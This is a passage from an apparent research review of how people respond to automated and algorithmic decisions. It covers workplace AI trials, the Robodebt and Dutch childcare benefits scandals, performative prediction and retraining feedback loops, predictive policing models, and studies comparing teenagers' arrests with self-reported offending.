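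Workers thought the machine's assignments were fairer. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that they also worked about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. The same algorithm produced both sets of lists, so the assignments differed only in how fair workers thought they were. Bai attributes the gain in efficiency to this impression.

This is the strongest sign in these experiments that perceived fairness changes behaviour, because the workers were doing their ordinary jobs and the effect was large. It does not prove the link, because the machine may have changed more than perceived fairness. A worker might think a machine tracks her speed more closely, or she might talk less when there is no one to talk to.

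Performance feedback judges the worker in a way that a list of items to fetch does not, and its results are less favourable. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment at a company that used AI to evaluate employees and recommend improvements. It found strong evidence that the AI's better feedback raised productivity, but that telling employees the feedback came from an AI lowered their productivity. The contrast with the warehouse fits Lee's distinction between mechanical tasks and tasks that require judgement.

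The warehouse result also depended on deception, since the person handing out lists only pretended to choose them. An employer could benefit from making a decision seem impartial without making it any more impartial.

In the largest test so far of replacing people with AI, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The 2026 version of the paper adds that more of them started work and stayed in the job, and that they were no less productive.

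In this trial the AI conducted interviews, but human recruiters evaluated them and made every hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's advantage was that it collected relevant information from each applicant in a more consistent, structured way. Retention may have been higher because this helped recruiters pick people who suited the job. Applicants may also have felt better treated, but the results could have occurred without that. The trial does at least show that being interviewed by a machine need not put people off a job.

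### Small stakes and short horizons

In the loan games, an application cost the equivalent of 15 cents in 2022 and 20 cents in 2024. The taxpayers in the study of EITC audits expected refunds of more than $4,000 on average, so a bad decision could cost them far more than it cost a player, possibly their rent money.

Experiments with small stakes may overestimate the effect of unfairness on some kinds of behaviour. Someone can turn down a 20-cent loan on principle, but not a mortgage from the only bank that will give her one. If players will not give up 20 cents to protest against a biased bank, real borrowers may be even less willing to give up a much larger loan. Experiments may instead underestimate the effect on behaviour that relieves anger or recovers a loss, such as lying on a form, because a larger loss gives people more reason to do it.

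The type of participant matters too. Gemalmaz and Yin recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who do such tasks for money and may be unusually good at ignoring everything but the pay. The researchers also gave players precise figures for how the bank treated each group. Real applicants seldom see such figures, and their impression of unfairness comes from a letter, a rumour or a neighbour who got the loan.

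The experiments' short duration is the harder limit to overcome. A loan game lasts less than half an hour, and the players' red or blue group has no meaning once it ends. In the Texas courts, by contrast, the benefit of avoiding a felony record was still growing after 20 years. Tyler's account also depends on a person's opinion of an authority as a whole, and a player has no past or future dealings with an imaginary bank. An experiment this short can show what people do straight after a decision, but not whether repeated unfair decisions gradually weaken the habit of obeying.

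Applicants present themselves as analytical because they think AI cannot judge emotions or intuition, and that belief may weaken as they get used to systems that seem to judge both. The effect could then disappear, or applicants could change how they present themselves in some other way.

The workplace trials involve real jobs and longer periods, but the workers and applicants mostly received tasks, feedback or interviews. None of these experiments followed people who had lost a benefit, a loan or a job to an automated decision they thought was wrong.

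## Case reports: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, governments relying partly on computers wrongly accused large numbers of people. Both left people with bills for thousands of dollars or euros, far more than anyone could lose in the experiments. Official inquiries have reconstructed what the agencies did, but there is much less evidence about how the accused people behaved afterwards.

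### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support had to declare their earnings each fortnight because the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Employers reported wages to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme now known as Robodebt compared the two records. If they did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system averaged the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the average as the recipient's income for each fortnight.

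Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and then loses 50 cents for each extra dollar. A student has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declares no earnings and collects the full $500 each time. She then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims no benefit, so she owes nothing.

Her employer reports paying her $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system also attributes $1,000 of income to each fortnight when she was out of work. That income would have cut her benefit by half of $900, or $450, so the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450 = $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $6,435.

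Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that averaging tends to fail for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department running the scheme had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. An internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

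The inquiry's overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the checks changed. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and asked employers for details if the recipient could not explain the mismatch. Under Robodebt, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the debt. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

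Robodebt made automated decisions using a fixed rule rather than a risk score. Under that rule, a mismatch between two records counted as evidence that someone had under-declared their income.

### Refunds, compensation and corruption findings

In 2016, members of an appeals tribunal began cancelling individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. In 2019, the government's senior legal adviser reached much the same conclusion, and that November the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

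The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, plain explanations of how they work and a body to audit them.

Separately from the refunds, the government paid about $112 million in compensation in 2022 to settle a class action. Information Age reported that, after an appeal, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives 15 May 2026 as the last day for late registrations.

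In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister. The NACC decided not to refer the two for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

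### What the accused Australians did

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department after it sent them a letter. Some never got the letter because the department had an old address. Others did not understand what they had to do, or thought their dealings with the benefits office were long over. The scheme then raised debts against them based on averaged income, treating their silence as evidence, as with the unanswered IRS audits. Some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector, so they cannot have ignored the letter because they thought the debt was unfair.

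Replying was not always safer. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, which was their true income for the year, and the system then averaged it and raised a debt.

Most people paid. *Editorial by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, written by a former government minister, puts the number of people who received unlawful debts at 416,000. About 92 per cent of them, or 381,000, later got refunds, which averaged just under $2,000. Much of this apparent compliance may have been involuntary, because the department took money out of current benefits and seized tax refunds. One Melbourne woman told Michael West Media that it had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning. The Royal Commission also concluded that some people paid money they did not owe because they were not practically or psychologically able to prove otherwise.

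The number of tribunal appeals would also be a poor measure of how many people thought their debt was wrong. To appeal, a person had to understand what had happened, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Complaints were easier to make, and in late 2016 and early 2017 there were enough to strain the department's complaints system.

The clearest evidence about whether people claimed welfare again is testimony. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission heard from people who would not claim again despite serious financial hardship. The newspaper also interviewed a man who had found his old payslips and proved that he owed nothing. He said he had decided never to seek welfare again because he no longer trusted the government. His decision resembles the fall in claims among some American taxpayers whom the IRS had audited and cleared.

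He now had a job, though. His manager at a community organisation said some of the people she worked with could not manage without the benefit. They might feel just as wronged and still claim every fortnight.

No published study seems to compare the later claims, tax filing or appeals of people who received a false debt with those of similar people who did not. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, reported a "dearth" of empirical research on Robodebt's impact. The Attorney-General's Department lists a loss of faith in government among the effects the Royal Commission identified, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* argues that the scheme also damaged trust in automation and the media, especially among people who depend on welfare. These conclusions are plausible, but they are not measurements of the same people's trust before and after a false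 debt.

### Dutch risk scores and all-or-nothing recovery

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. The score affected which parents came under suspicion, but the amount they had to repay for a mistake depended on the recovery rules.

The tax office took a position later known as "all-or-nothing". Parents who failed to meet the conditions, even partly, had to repay the whole benefit, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers 90 per cent (€9,000) and the mother pays €1,000. If she can prove only €800 of her share, the proven cost is €9,800 and the benefit should have been €8,820. She would have to repay €180 under a proportionate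 rule, but €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies any bias in who gets checked. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 families, 10 per cent of whom have made this small mistake, and the office checks 5 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Five families in the first group and ten in the second would get a bill. The five extra bills would cost the second group €900 in total under the proportionate rule and €45,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

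The Dutch tax office admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had processed data on applicants' nationality unlawfully, including by using it as an indicator in the system that flagged risky applications. It fined the office €2.75 million in 2021.

Officials also made collective accusations without relying on a score. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 on what DutchNews.nl (2020) calls a "group-based approach", in which officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud could treat the parents who used it as suspects too. The committee found that the tax office had run the benefit as a mass process and rarely looked at individual circumstances, even when a mistake was purely administrative. The government resigned in January 2021.

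Between 2004 and 2019, tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Going to court did not help many of them. A second parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). If parents stopped appealing during those years, it may simply have been because they expected to lose.

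The second inquiry also blamed parliament, which had passed the laws and failed to correct them, and warned that such a scandal "could easily happen again".

### Trust and unclaimed benefits in the Netherlands

Most of the Dutch figures on trust describe the general public. I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (2021), a poll for the newspaper NRC, covered three controversies: the benefits affair, gas drilling in Groningen and the handling of the pandemic. Respondents said the benefits affair had damaged their trust in government the most. But most of them had presumably only read about it, and people are not always right about why their opinions have changed.

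National trends cannot show whether the childcare benefits affair reduced trust in government, because the scandal came to a head during the pandemic. Van der Heijden and Oberman report in *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* that 69 per cent of the Dutch population trusted the government at the start of the pandemic and only 29 per cent did a year and a half later. A comparison of trust before and after the government resigned would therefore include the effect of lockdowns.

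Trust has not recovered since. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, 21 per cent of people trusted politicians in 2025 and 25 per cent trusted the lower house of parliament. But 47 per cent trusted civil servants, even though civil servants had sent out the demands. The public does not seem to mainly blame the officials, although the parents themselves may.

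Van der Grient and Kay (2021), in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*, asked parents who may have been victims about money, work, housing, family life and trust in government, to help the agency running the compensation scheme understand their needs. The survey can show how these parents felt afterwards, but not how much the affair changed their trust, since low earners with few qualifications often trust the government less to begin with.

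The best figures on unclaimed benefits come from the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research institute. In *Onbenut recht*, Verberk, Hofland and Presse (2025) measured the share of eligible households that left each of three benefits unclaimed between 2018 and 2021. The share rose for housing and healthcare benefits but fell for a benefit for families with children.

The figures do not fit very well with the idea that fear of the tax office could have led more people to leave benefits unclaimed. Gemeente.nu's *Ruim 1 miljard aan toeslagen onbenut* reports that the share of eligible households not claiming housing benefit rose from 10 to 12 per cent, probably because more people became eligible in 2020. The increase for healthcare benefit was smaller, from almost 11 to just over 12 per cent. One might expect the scandal to have frightened parents most, yet unclaimed family benefit fell.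 The research also leaves out childcare benefit, the one at the centre of the affair, and does not give separate figures for the affair's victims.

Two studies of why people don't claim benefits give different impressions of the role of fear. *Waarom laten mensen toeslagen liggen?* surveyed people who were all entitled to healthcare benefit. Of these, 20 per cent were sure they were not entitled, and another 26 per cent did not know. People who doubted their entitlement or felt little need for the money were less likely to claim. Fear of having to repay the benefit had no detectable link with claiming.

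In interviews for Wijzer in geldzaken's *Geldgesprekken met mensen met geldzorgen* (2022), by contrast, people in financial difficulty gave fear as one of their main reasons for not applying. Both findings could be right. A large bill is a bigger threat to someone already in debt, and if such people are a small part of a general survey, their fear may not show up in its results. However, the reasons people give in interviews are not always the ones that decide what they do.

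There seems to be no published comparison of later benefit claims between falsely accused Dutch parents and similar parents who were not accused. The evidence on payment and contact with the tax office is also mostly testimony.

### What an inquiry can and cannot establish

The Australian Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Such evidence can show how a decision came about. Without it, few researchers would have learned that officials deliberately left a phone number off a letter, or that the department already knew averaged debts were usually wrong. Testimony can also show that a reaction occurs and what it felt like. The Commission concluded that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", which is close to what labelling theorists describe.

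Testimony cannot show how common a reaction was. The Commission received 1,099 submissions, about one for every 380 of the 416,000 people with an unlawful debt, and not all the submissions came from recipients. People with strong feelings are also more likely to come forward. If 5 per cent of those with an unlawful debt had decided never to claim again, that would be 20,800 people, and if 0.5 per cent had, it would be 2,080. Either would be more than enough people to fill every hearing with similar stories.

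An inquiry usually has no comparison group either. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected Dutch parents from their homes. This shows how much hardship there was among these families, but some of the removals would have happened without the affair, so the total does not show how many it caused. CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) therefore built a comparison group and took account of household circumstances, education, income and use of care services. Researchers could study benefit claims in the same way. In Australia, they might also compare people who got their notices early with people who got them months later, if the order was roughly arbitrary.

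Even then, they would have to decide who counts as wrongly accused. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) cites reporting by NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NRC based this on seven closely involved sources and internal documents. Suppose a study counted 40,000 compensated parents as victims, but half of them had not been wronged. If false accusations lowered the later claim rate by 20 percentage points among real victims, and the rate among the other parents did not change, the study would find a fall of only 10 points.

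Neither case isolates the effect of automation. Robodebt began with a manual version in which staff used the same tax data to raise debts when people did not reply, so a human could make the same error. The computer added speed and scale. The full version of Robodebt also had no legal basis, shifted the burden of proof and gave people little chance to speak to anyone. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined a family whether an official or a risk score had selected its file. A parent who never claimed again might have been reacting to the computer, the accusation, the size of the bill or the years of fighting it. To separate these causes, researchers would need cases where a computer applied a lawful and proportionate rule, or where officials applied the harsh one without a computer.

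## What happens when a system learns from people who have reacted

An agency that changes how people behave also changes the data it will use to build its next score. If audited taxpayers stop filing, next year's tax records leave them out. If people lose their jobs because of a "high risk" mark and some of them then offend, arrest records will include more people the old score ranked as risky. Researchers call it a feedback loop when a system's decisions alter the data its owners later use to judge it or retrain it (fit the score again to newer records).

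Most research on these loops is mathematical. Researchers can work out what follows from a reaction of a given strength, but they usually choose that strength themselves.

### Predictions that change their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and so make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). They assumed only that the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. If a forecast of 0 per cent leads to an outcome above 0, and a forecast of 100 per cent leads to one below 100, then some forecast in between must equal the outcome it produces.

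In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced the problem to machine learning as "performative prediction", or prediction that changes the thing predicted. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source, but in performative prediction the source depends on the model in use. A lender with a strict model, for example, sees different applicants and default rates from a lender with a lenient one. The "distribution map" is the rule that links each model to the data that result from using it.

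A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that appear once it is in use. The model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its use gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them even if a better model exists.

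### A retraining example

Suppose 20 per cent of people would break a rule if nobody scored them, and a score *s* changes each person's probability of breaking it to

*p* = 0.20 + *k* × *s*

Here *k* is the strength of the reaction. It is positive if a higher score makes people more likely to break the rule, for example through defiance or lost work, and negative if a higher score deters them. The agency has no information that distinguishes one person from another, so it gives everyone the same score. Each year it sets that score to the share of people who broke the rule the year before.

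| | *k* = 0.3 (defiance) | *k* = −0.3 (deterrence) |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Second score | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| Third score | 0.278 | 0.158 |
| Fourth score | 0.283 | 0.153 |
| Resting point | 0.286 | 0.154 |

The score equals the rate it produces at 0.20 ÷ (1 − *k*). Each retraining multiplies the gap between the score and this value by *k*, so the score settles there only if *k* lies between −1 and 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives the same formula for a more general model in which people differ.

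At either resting point the score is perfectly calibrated. Exactly 28.6 per cent of people with a score of 28.6 per cent break the rule, for example, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. Yet the system has raised rule-breaking by 43 per cent in the first case and cut it by almost a quarter in the second. Good accuracy therefore does not show that a system has left behaviour unchanged.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general version. An agency can always find predictions that match the outcomes, however people react to them, and the data will then look as if the predictions had no influence. Such predictions can also be useless. In a hypothetical extreme case, each person's probability of breaking the rule becomes equal to their score, so any score is calibrated. If an agency gave everyone a score of 50 per cent, about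 half of them would break the rule. The agency would have caused all the rule-breaking, and its scores would not help it tell one person from another.

The stable score need not have the lowest error either. Error here is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with a violation counted as 1 and compliance as 0. With *k* = 0.3, the stable score has an error of 0.204. A score of 0.125 lowers the error to 0.194, even though nearly 24 per cent of people then break the rule, because a lower score provokes fewer violations and rarer events are easier to predict. With *k* = −0.3, the error is lowest at a score of 0.219, when only 13 per cent break the rule, so the agency would predict best by exaggerating the danger and frightening people into complying.

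A system's owners can reduce its errors by describing people better or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

### When retraining settles

The 2020 work gives a condition for models of any size, which depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the error curve bends upwards around the best model. Smoothness, β, is the most that a given shift in the data can change the slope of that curve. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

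ε < γ ÷ β

and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ ÷ γ. In other words, the change in the best model must be smaller than the change in the model that caused it. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of *k*, which gives the same limit of 1.

Suppose instead that people are very easily frightened, with *k* = −1.2. A score of 0.20 frightens everyone into complying. The agency records no violations and sets the score to 0, so the fear disappears and 20 per cent break the rule again. The score keeps alternating between 0.20 and 0 and never reaches the stable value of 0.091.

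Hardt's remedy is to penalise high scores during retraining. If the penalty makes the agency divide each observed rate by 1.5, the swings die down and the score settles at 0.074. This is too low, because 11 per cent of people then break the rule, but the agency can use it to calculate the stable score. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty works however strong the reaction is, provided that some part of the outcome, such as the 20 per cent baseline in the example, does not depend on the model.

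Hardt also shows how to calculate *k* from two successive retrainings. In the defiance column, the score rises by 0.060 and then by 0.018, so *k* is 0.018 ÷ 0.060 = 0.3. An agency could try this on its own files, but the method assumes that nothing else changes. If a recession raised the baseline from 20 to 21 per cent before the third score, the same calculation would give 0.47. Because *k* combines every way a score affects the record, the agency also could not tell from it whether anyone felt unfairly treated.

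### Cutoffs

The 2020 condition requires small changes in a model to have small effects on people. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that this requirement fails whenever someone acts on a cutoff, as doctors do when they treat every patient above a certain risk.

Suppose a certain type of taxpayer files a faulty return 25 per cent of the time without audits and 15 per cent of the time with them, and the agency audits everyone with a score of 20 per cent or more. If it gives these taxpayers a score of 25 per cent, it audits them and their rate falls to 15. If it gives them a score of 15 per cent, it does not audit them and their rate rises to 25. No score can match the rate that follows from it, and retraining alternates between 15 and 25 per cent.

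Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the agency choose between models at random. In the tax example, it could give each taxpayer a score of either 20 per cent or just below, with equal probability. It would then audit half the taxpayers, the overall rate would be 20 per cent, and no fixed score would fit the pooled data noticeably better. Their earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), shows that many standard learning methods reach a stable mixture of this kind however people react.

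The newer work greatly reduces how many models the agency must try out on the public first, which matters because a tax agency might manage only one new model a year. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when the 2020 condition holds, the agency can average the mixture into one stable model and stop using the coin. An agency that uses the coin treats identical taxpayers differently, and these papers do not cover how fair taxpayers would find that.

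### Outcomes that nobody observes

So far the agency has seen what everyone did. But a lender learns whether someone would repay only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it releases him. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such partial records can go wrong even if nobody reacts.

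They prove it with a deliberately simple case. Put in terms of lending, every applicant would repay, but 90 per cent belong to one group and 10 per cent to another. The model can treat the groups alike or favour the smaller one by any amount up to a fixed limit. With complete records, retraining would make it treat them alike. But if the lender starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group, it refuses everyone in the larger one. Refused applicants can't show that they would repay, so the lender sees repayments only from the smaller group, and retraining pushes the preference to its limit.

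Valdrighi and colleagues suggest giving each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that the resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the true stable model, and that the bound shrinks as the lender observes more outcomes or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to what the lender would have achieved with complete records.

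### People who leave

People can also drop out of the data by choice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled services such as speech recognition, which companies train on their users' data. In each round, a fixed number of new users arrive and some existing users leave. The more mistakes the service makes with a group, the more of that group's users leave. In the simplest version, a group with a 20 per cent error rate loses 20 per cent of its existing users each round.

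If 1,000 new users join each of two groups every round, and each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, a group with a 20 per cent error rate settles at 5,000 users and a group with a 10 per cent error rate settles at 10,000. The larger group then supplies two thirds of the data, so a company that minimises its average error will favour that group the next time it retrains. The smaller group's errors rise and more of its members leave.

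Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. In one simulation, two groups began with the same number of users and similarly high accuracy. By chance one group lost slightly more users, and after 500 rounds it supplied almost no data. Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this by giving extra weight during training to the people for whom the model made the largest errors, which does not require knowing who belongs to which group. They consider the method unsuitable for lending, criminal justice and admissions.

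*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that common fairness rules can worsen a group's under-representation in the data. Suppose a lender follows one such rule by approving the same share of two groups, but each month its decisions are wrong for 10 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B, and people leave when the lender gets their case wrong. With 100 new applicants from each group every month, Group A settles at 1,000 people and Group B at about 333. Group B then supplies only a quarter of the data, so the next model will fit it less well.

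According to Zhang and colleagues, the imbalance can keep growing under equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or a single cutoff for everyone. Equal error rates would preserve the balance in this case because people leave because of errors. If they left because of refusals instead, the lender would need a different rule.

The choice of rule therefore depends on why people leave, but neither team observed anyone leaving. Zhang and colleagues assumed a formula and left measurement to future work. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 online workers do a short typing task with an autocomplete system, asked whether they would keep using it, and simulated the rest from their answers. In the loan games described earlier, players left when their own chances of a loan fell, but not when they saw another group doing better. This supports the assumption that bad service drives people away,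 but not the addition of a separate term for resentment at unequal treatment.

The American audits provide better evidence that people leave in large numbers, since many of those audited stopped filing. The effect on a retrained score depends on who leaves. Suppose an agency audits 1,000 claimants, of whom 600 are entitled to the credit and 400 are not. If 300 entitled and 100 unentitled people leave, the share of faulty claims among the rest rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the agency will rate such claimants as riskier although nobody has started to cheat. If the same number leave but only 100 of them are entitled, the share falls to 17 per cent.

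### Police who find crime where they look

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn containing a red ball for each past incident in Area A and a black ball for each one in Area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

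In an urn model of predictive policing, the mix of balls determines how often police visit each area. When two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run mix depends on the starting mix and on luck. When an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to Area A and 11 per cent of visits to Area B, the officer ends up going only to Area B, although it has just 52 per cent of the crime. In a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, one of two areas should have received 57 per cent of the police but ended up with all of them.

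Residents also report crime without being visited, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends the officer to Area B about 54 per cent of the time, close to the correct 52. But this result depends on people reporting crime at its true rate however the police treat them. If residents who think the police are unfair stop calling, their area will look safer in the reports than it is.

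The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of incidents from areas that police visit more often. If both areas have a 10 per cent crime rate and the officer spends 900 days in Area A and 100 in Area B, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 per cent of the incidents from A and 10 per cent of those from B leaves nine each, which matches the equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues got similar results when they applied the correction to the input data for PredPol, a commercial system, although its predictions remained noisy.

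Nobody in this model becomes more or less likely to commit a crime. The feedback loop exists only in the records, so closer watching can produce the rise in recorded crime that we would expect if people were reacting with defiance.

### Measured and assumed reactions

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no study that had deployed a series of models and recorded how people responded to each. Such a study would be expensive and sometimes unethical, so researchers instead write a formula for the reaction and apply it to invented data or a fixed set of real records.

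Perhaps the most common formula describes people who change what the system can measure about them, such as their payment patterns, to get a better score. In this formula their real chance of default stays the same, so it cannot represent someone who defaults because of the score. The basic framework also treats people as if each model were the first they had encountered, so it does not account for resentment that builds up, although some newer versions allow for gradual change.

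The studies in earlier sections can suggest rough values of *k*. The table shows where a 20 per cent rate would settle after repeated retraining, assuming each decision is equivalent to the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1.

| Evidence | Change in the outcome | *k* | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: prosecution instead of a dropped case | Up 29 points in two years | 0.29 | 28.2% |
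| Virginia: conviction without imprisonment instead of dismissal | Up 10 points in one year | 0.10 | 22.2% |
| Surveys: feeling treated less fairly by one standard deviation | Up 4 points if the correlation of .10 is wholly causal | 0.04 | 20.8% |
| Canberra: court instead of a conference | No significant difference | About 0 | About 20% |
| Washington State: penalties for drink-driving | Down by up to 2 points | −0.02 | 19.6% |

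The defiance example, which sets *k* at 0.3, matches the largest of these estimates. But that estimate covers only borderline defendants and includes every effect of prosecution on them. The value for perceived unfairness alone is far smaller and would raise rule-breaking by less than 1 percentage point. No estimate in the table supports deterrence as strong as −0.3, and the fall in claims after the American audits cannot be attributed to deterrence alone.

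All these values are well below 1 in magnitude, which suggests that retraining would settle if reactions grew in proportion to the score, but decisions rarely scale with the score. Suppose an agency acts on everyone who scores at least 0.70, and its action raises later offending by 29 percentage points. The outcome jumps by 0.29 between scores of 0.69 and 0.70, which makes *k* equal to 29 at that point. If the agency uses a cutoff, a moderate reaction from each person is enough to violate the 2020 condition.

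When a reaction builds up over decades, as in the Texas courts, a lender or court that retrains its system every year would pick up only the first part of it, and its score could keep drifting long after it seemed to have settled.

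## How to tell changed behaviour from changed records

An agency that retrains a scoring model uses records of arrests, disallowed claims and missed payments, which may not match what people did. Researchers can check these records against what people say in confidence about their own rule-breaking. Criminologists have done this mostly with teenagers.

### Teenagers after a first arrest

Liberman and colleagues studied 1,249 young people in Chicago. They matched 43 who had been arrested for the first time with 126 who had never been arrested but were about as likely to be, given their background and earlier behaviour. An arrest raised the chance of another arrest much more than it raised offending, and the two effects were largely independent. The researchers suggest that police and teachers watch arrested teenagers more closely and tolerate less from them. With only 43 arrestees, the size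 of the effects is uncertain.

Boers, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *The Short-Term Impact of Formal Controls on Subsequent Offending*. They identified 37 teenagers in Peterborough, England, and 88 in Duisburg, Germany, who had an official contact with the justice system at about 15, usually without being convicted. They compared these teenagers with others who had no such contact but were similar on dozens of characteristics, including earlier offending. The table shows the estimated effect of the contact over the following year, in percentage points, with the plausible range in brackets.

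| Outcome | Peterborough | Duisburg |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence, by the teenager's own account | +3.7 (−4.1 to 12.1) | +1.7 (−9.5 to 10.9) |
| A new official contact | +22.7 (16.4 to 27.6) | +15.2 (8.6 to 18.9) |

The ranges are consistent with a real increase in offending, but even a large one would explain little of the rise in contacts. In the whole Peterborough sample, about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds admitted an offence that year and about 6 per cent had an official contact, or roughly one person with a contact for every five who admitted an offence. At that ratio, a 12-point rise in offending would raise contacts by about 2.4 points.

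The reason contacts rose is less clear. English police at the time had orders to look actively for young offenders, while German police mainly responded to reports, which would fit the larger effect in Peterborough. But Boers and colleagues point out that the public reports most juvenile crime and that police seldom investigate minor cases in depth. Another possibility they suggest is that teenagers with a police record commit more serious versions of the same offences, which a questionnaire that records only "assault" would miss.

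*Under the Radar or Under Arrest*, a California study by Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, compared 532 boys after their first arrest with 99 boys who admitted similar offences but had never been arrested. Over the next six months, police arrested 114 of the 527 previously arrested boys with complete records (22 per cent) and none of the 99 others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the offences the boys admitted during those months. Many of the arrested boys were on probation, so an official was already checking on them, and their schools may have known about it.

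The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the 99 boys partly for never having been caught, and some may have been good at avoiding the police. These boys reported slightly more crime by their parents than the arrested boys did, and Beardslee and colleagues wonder whether those parents had taught their sons how to escape notice.

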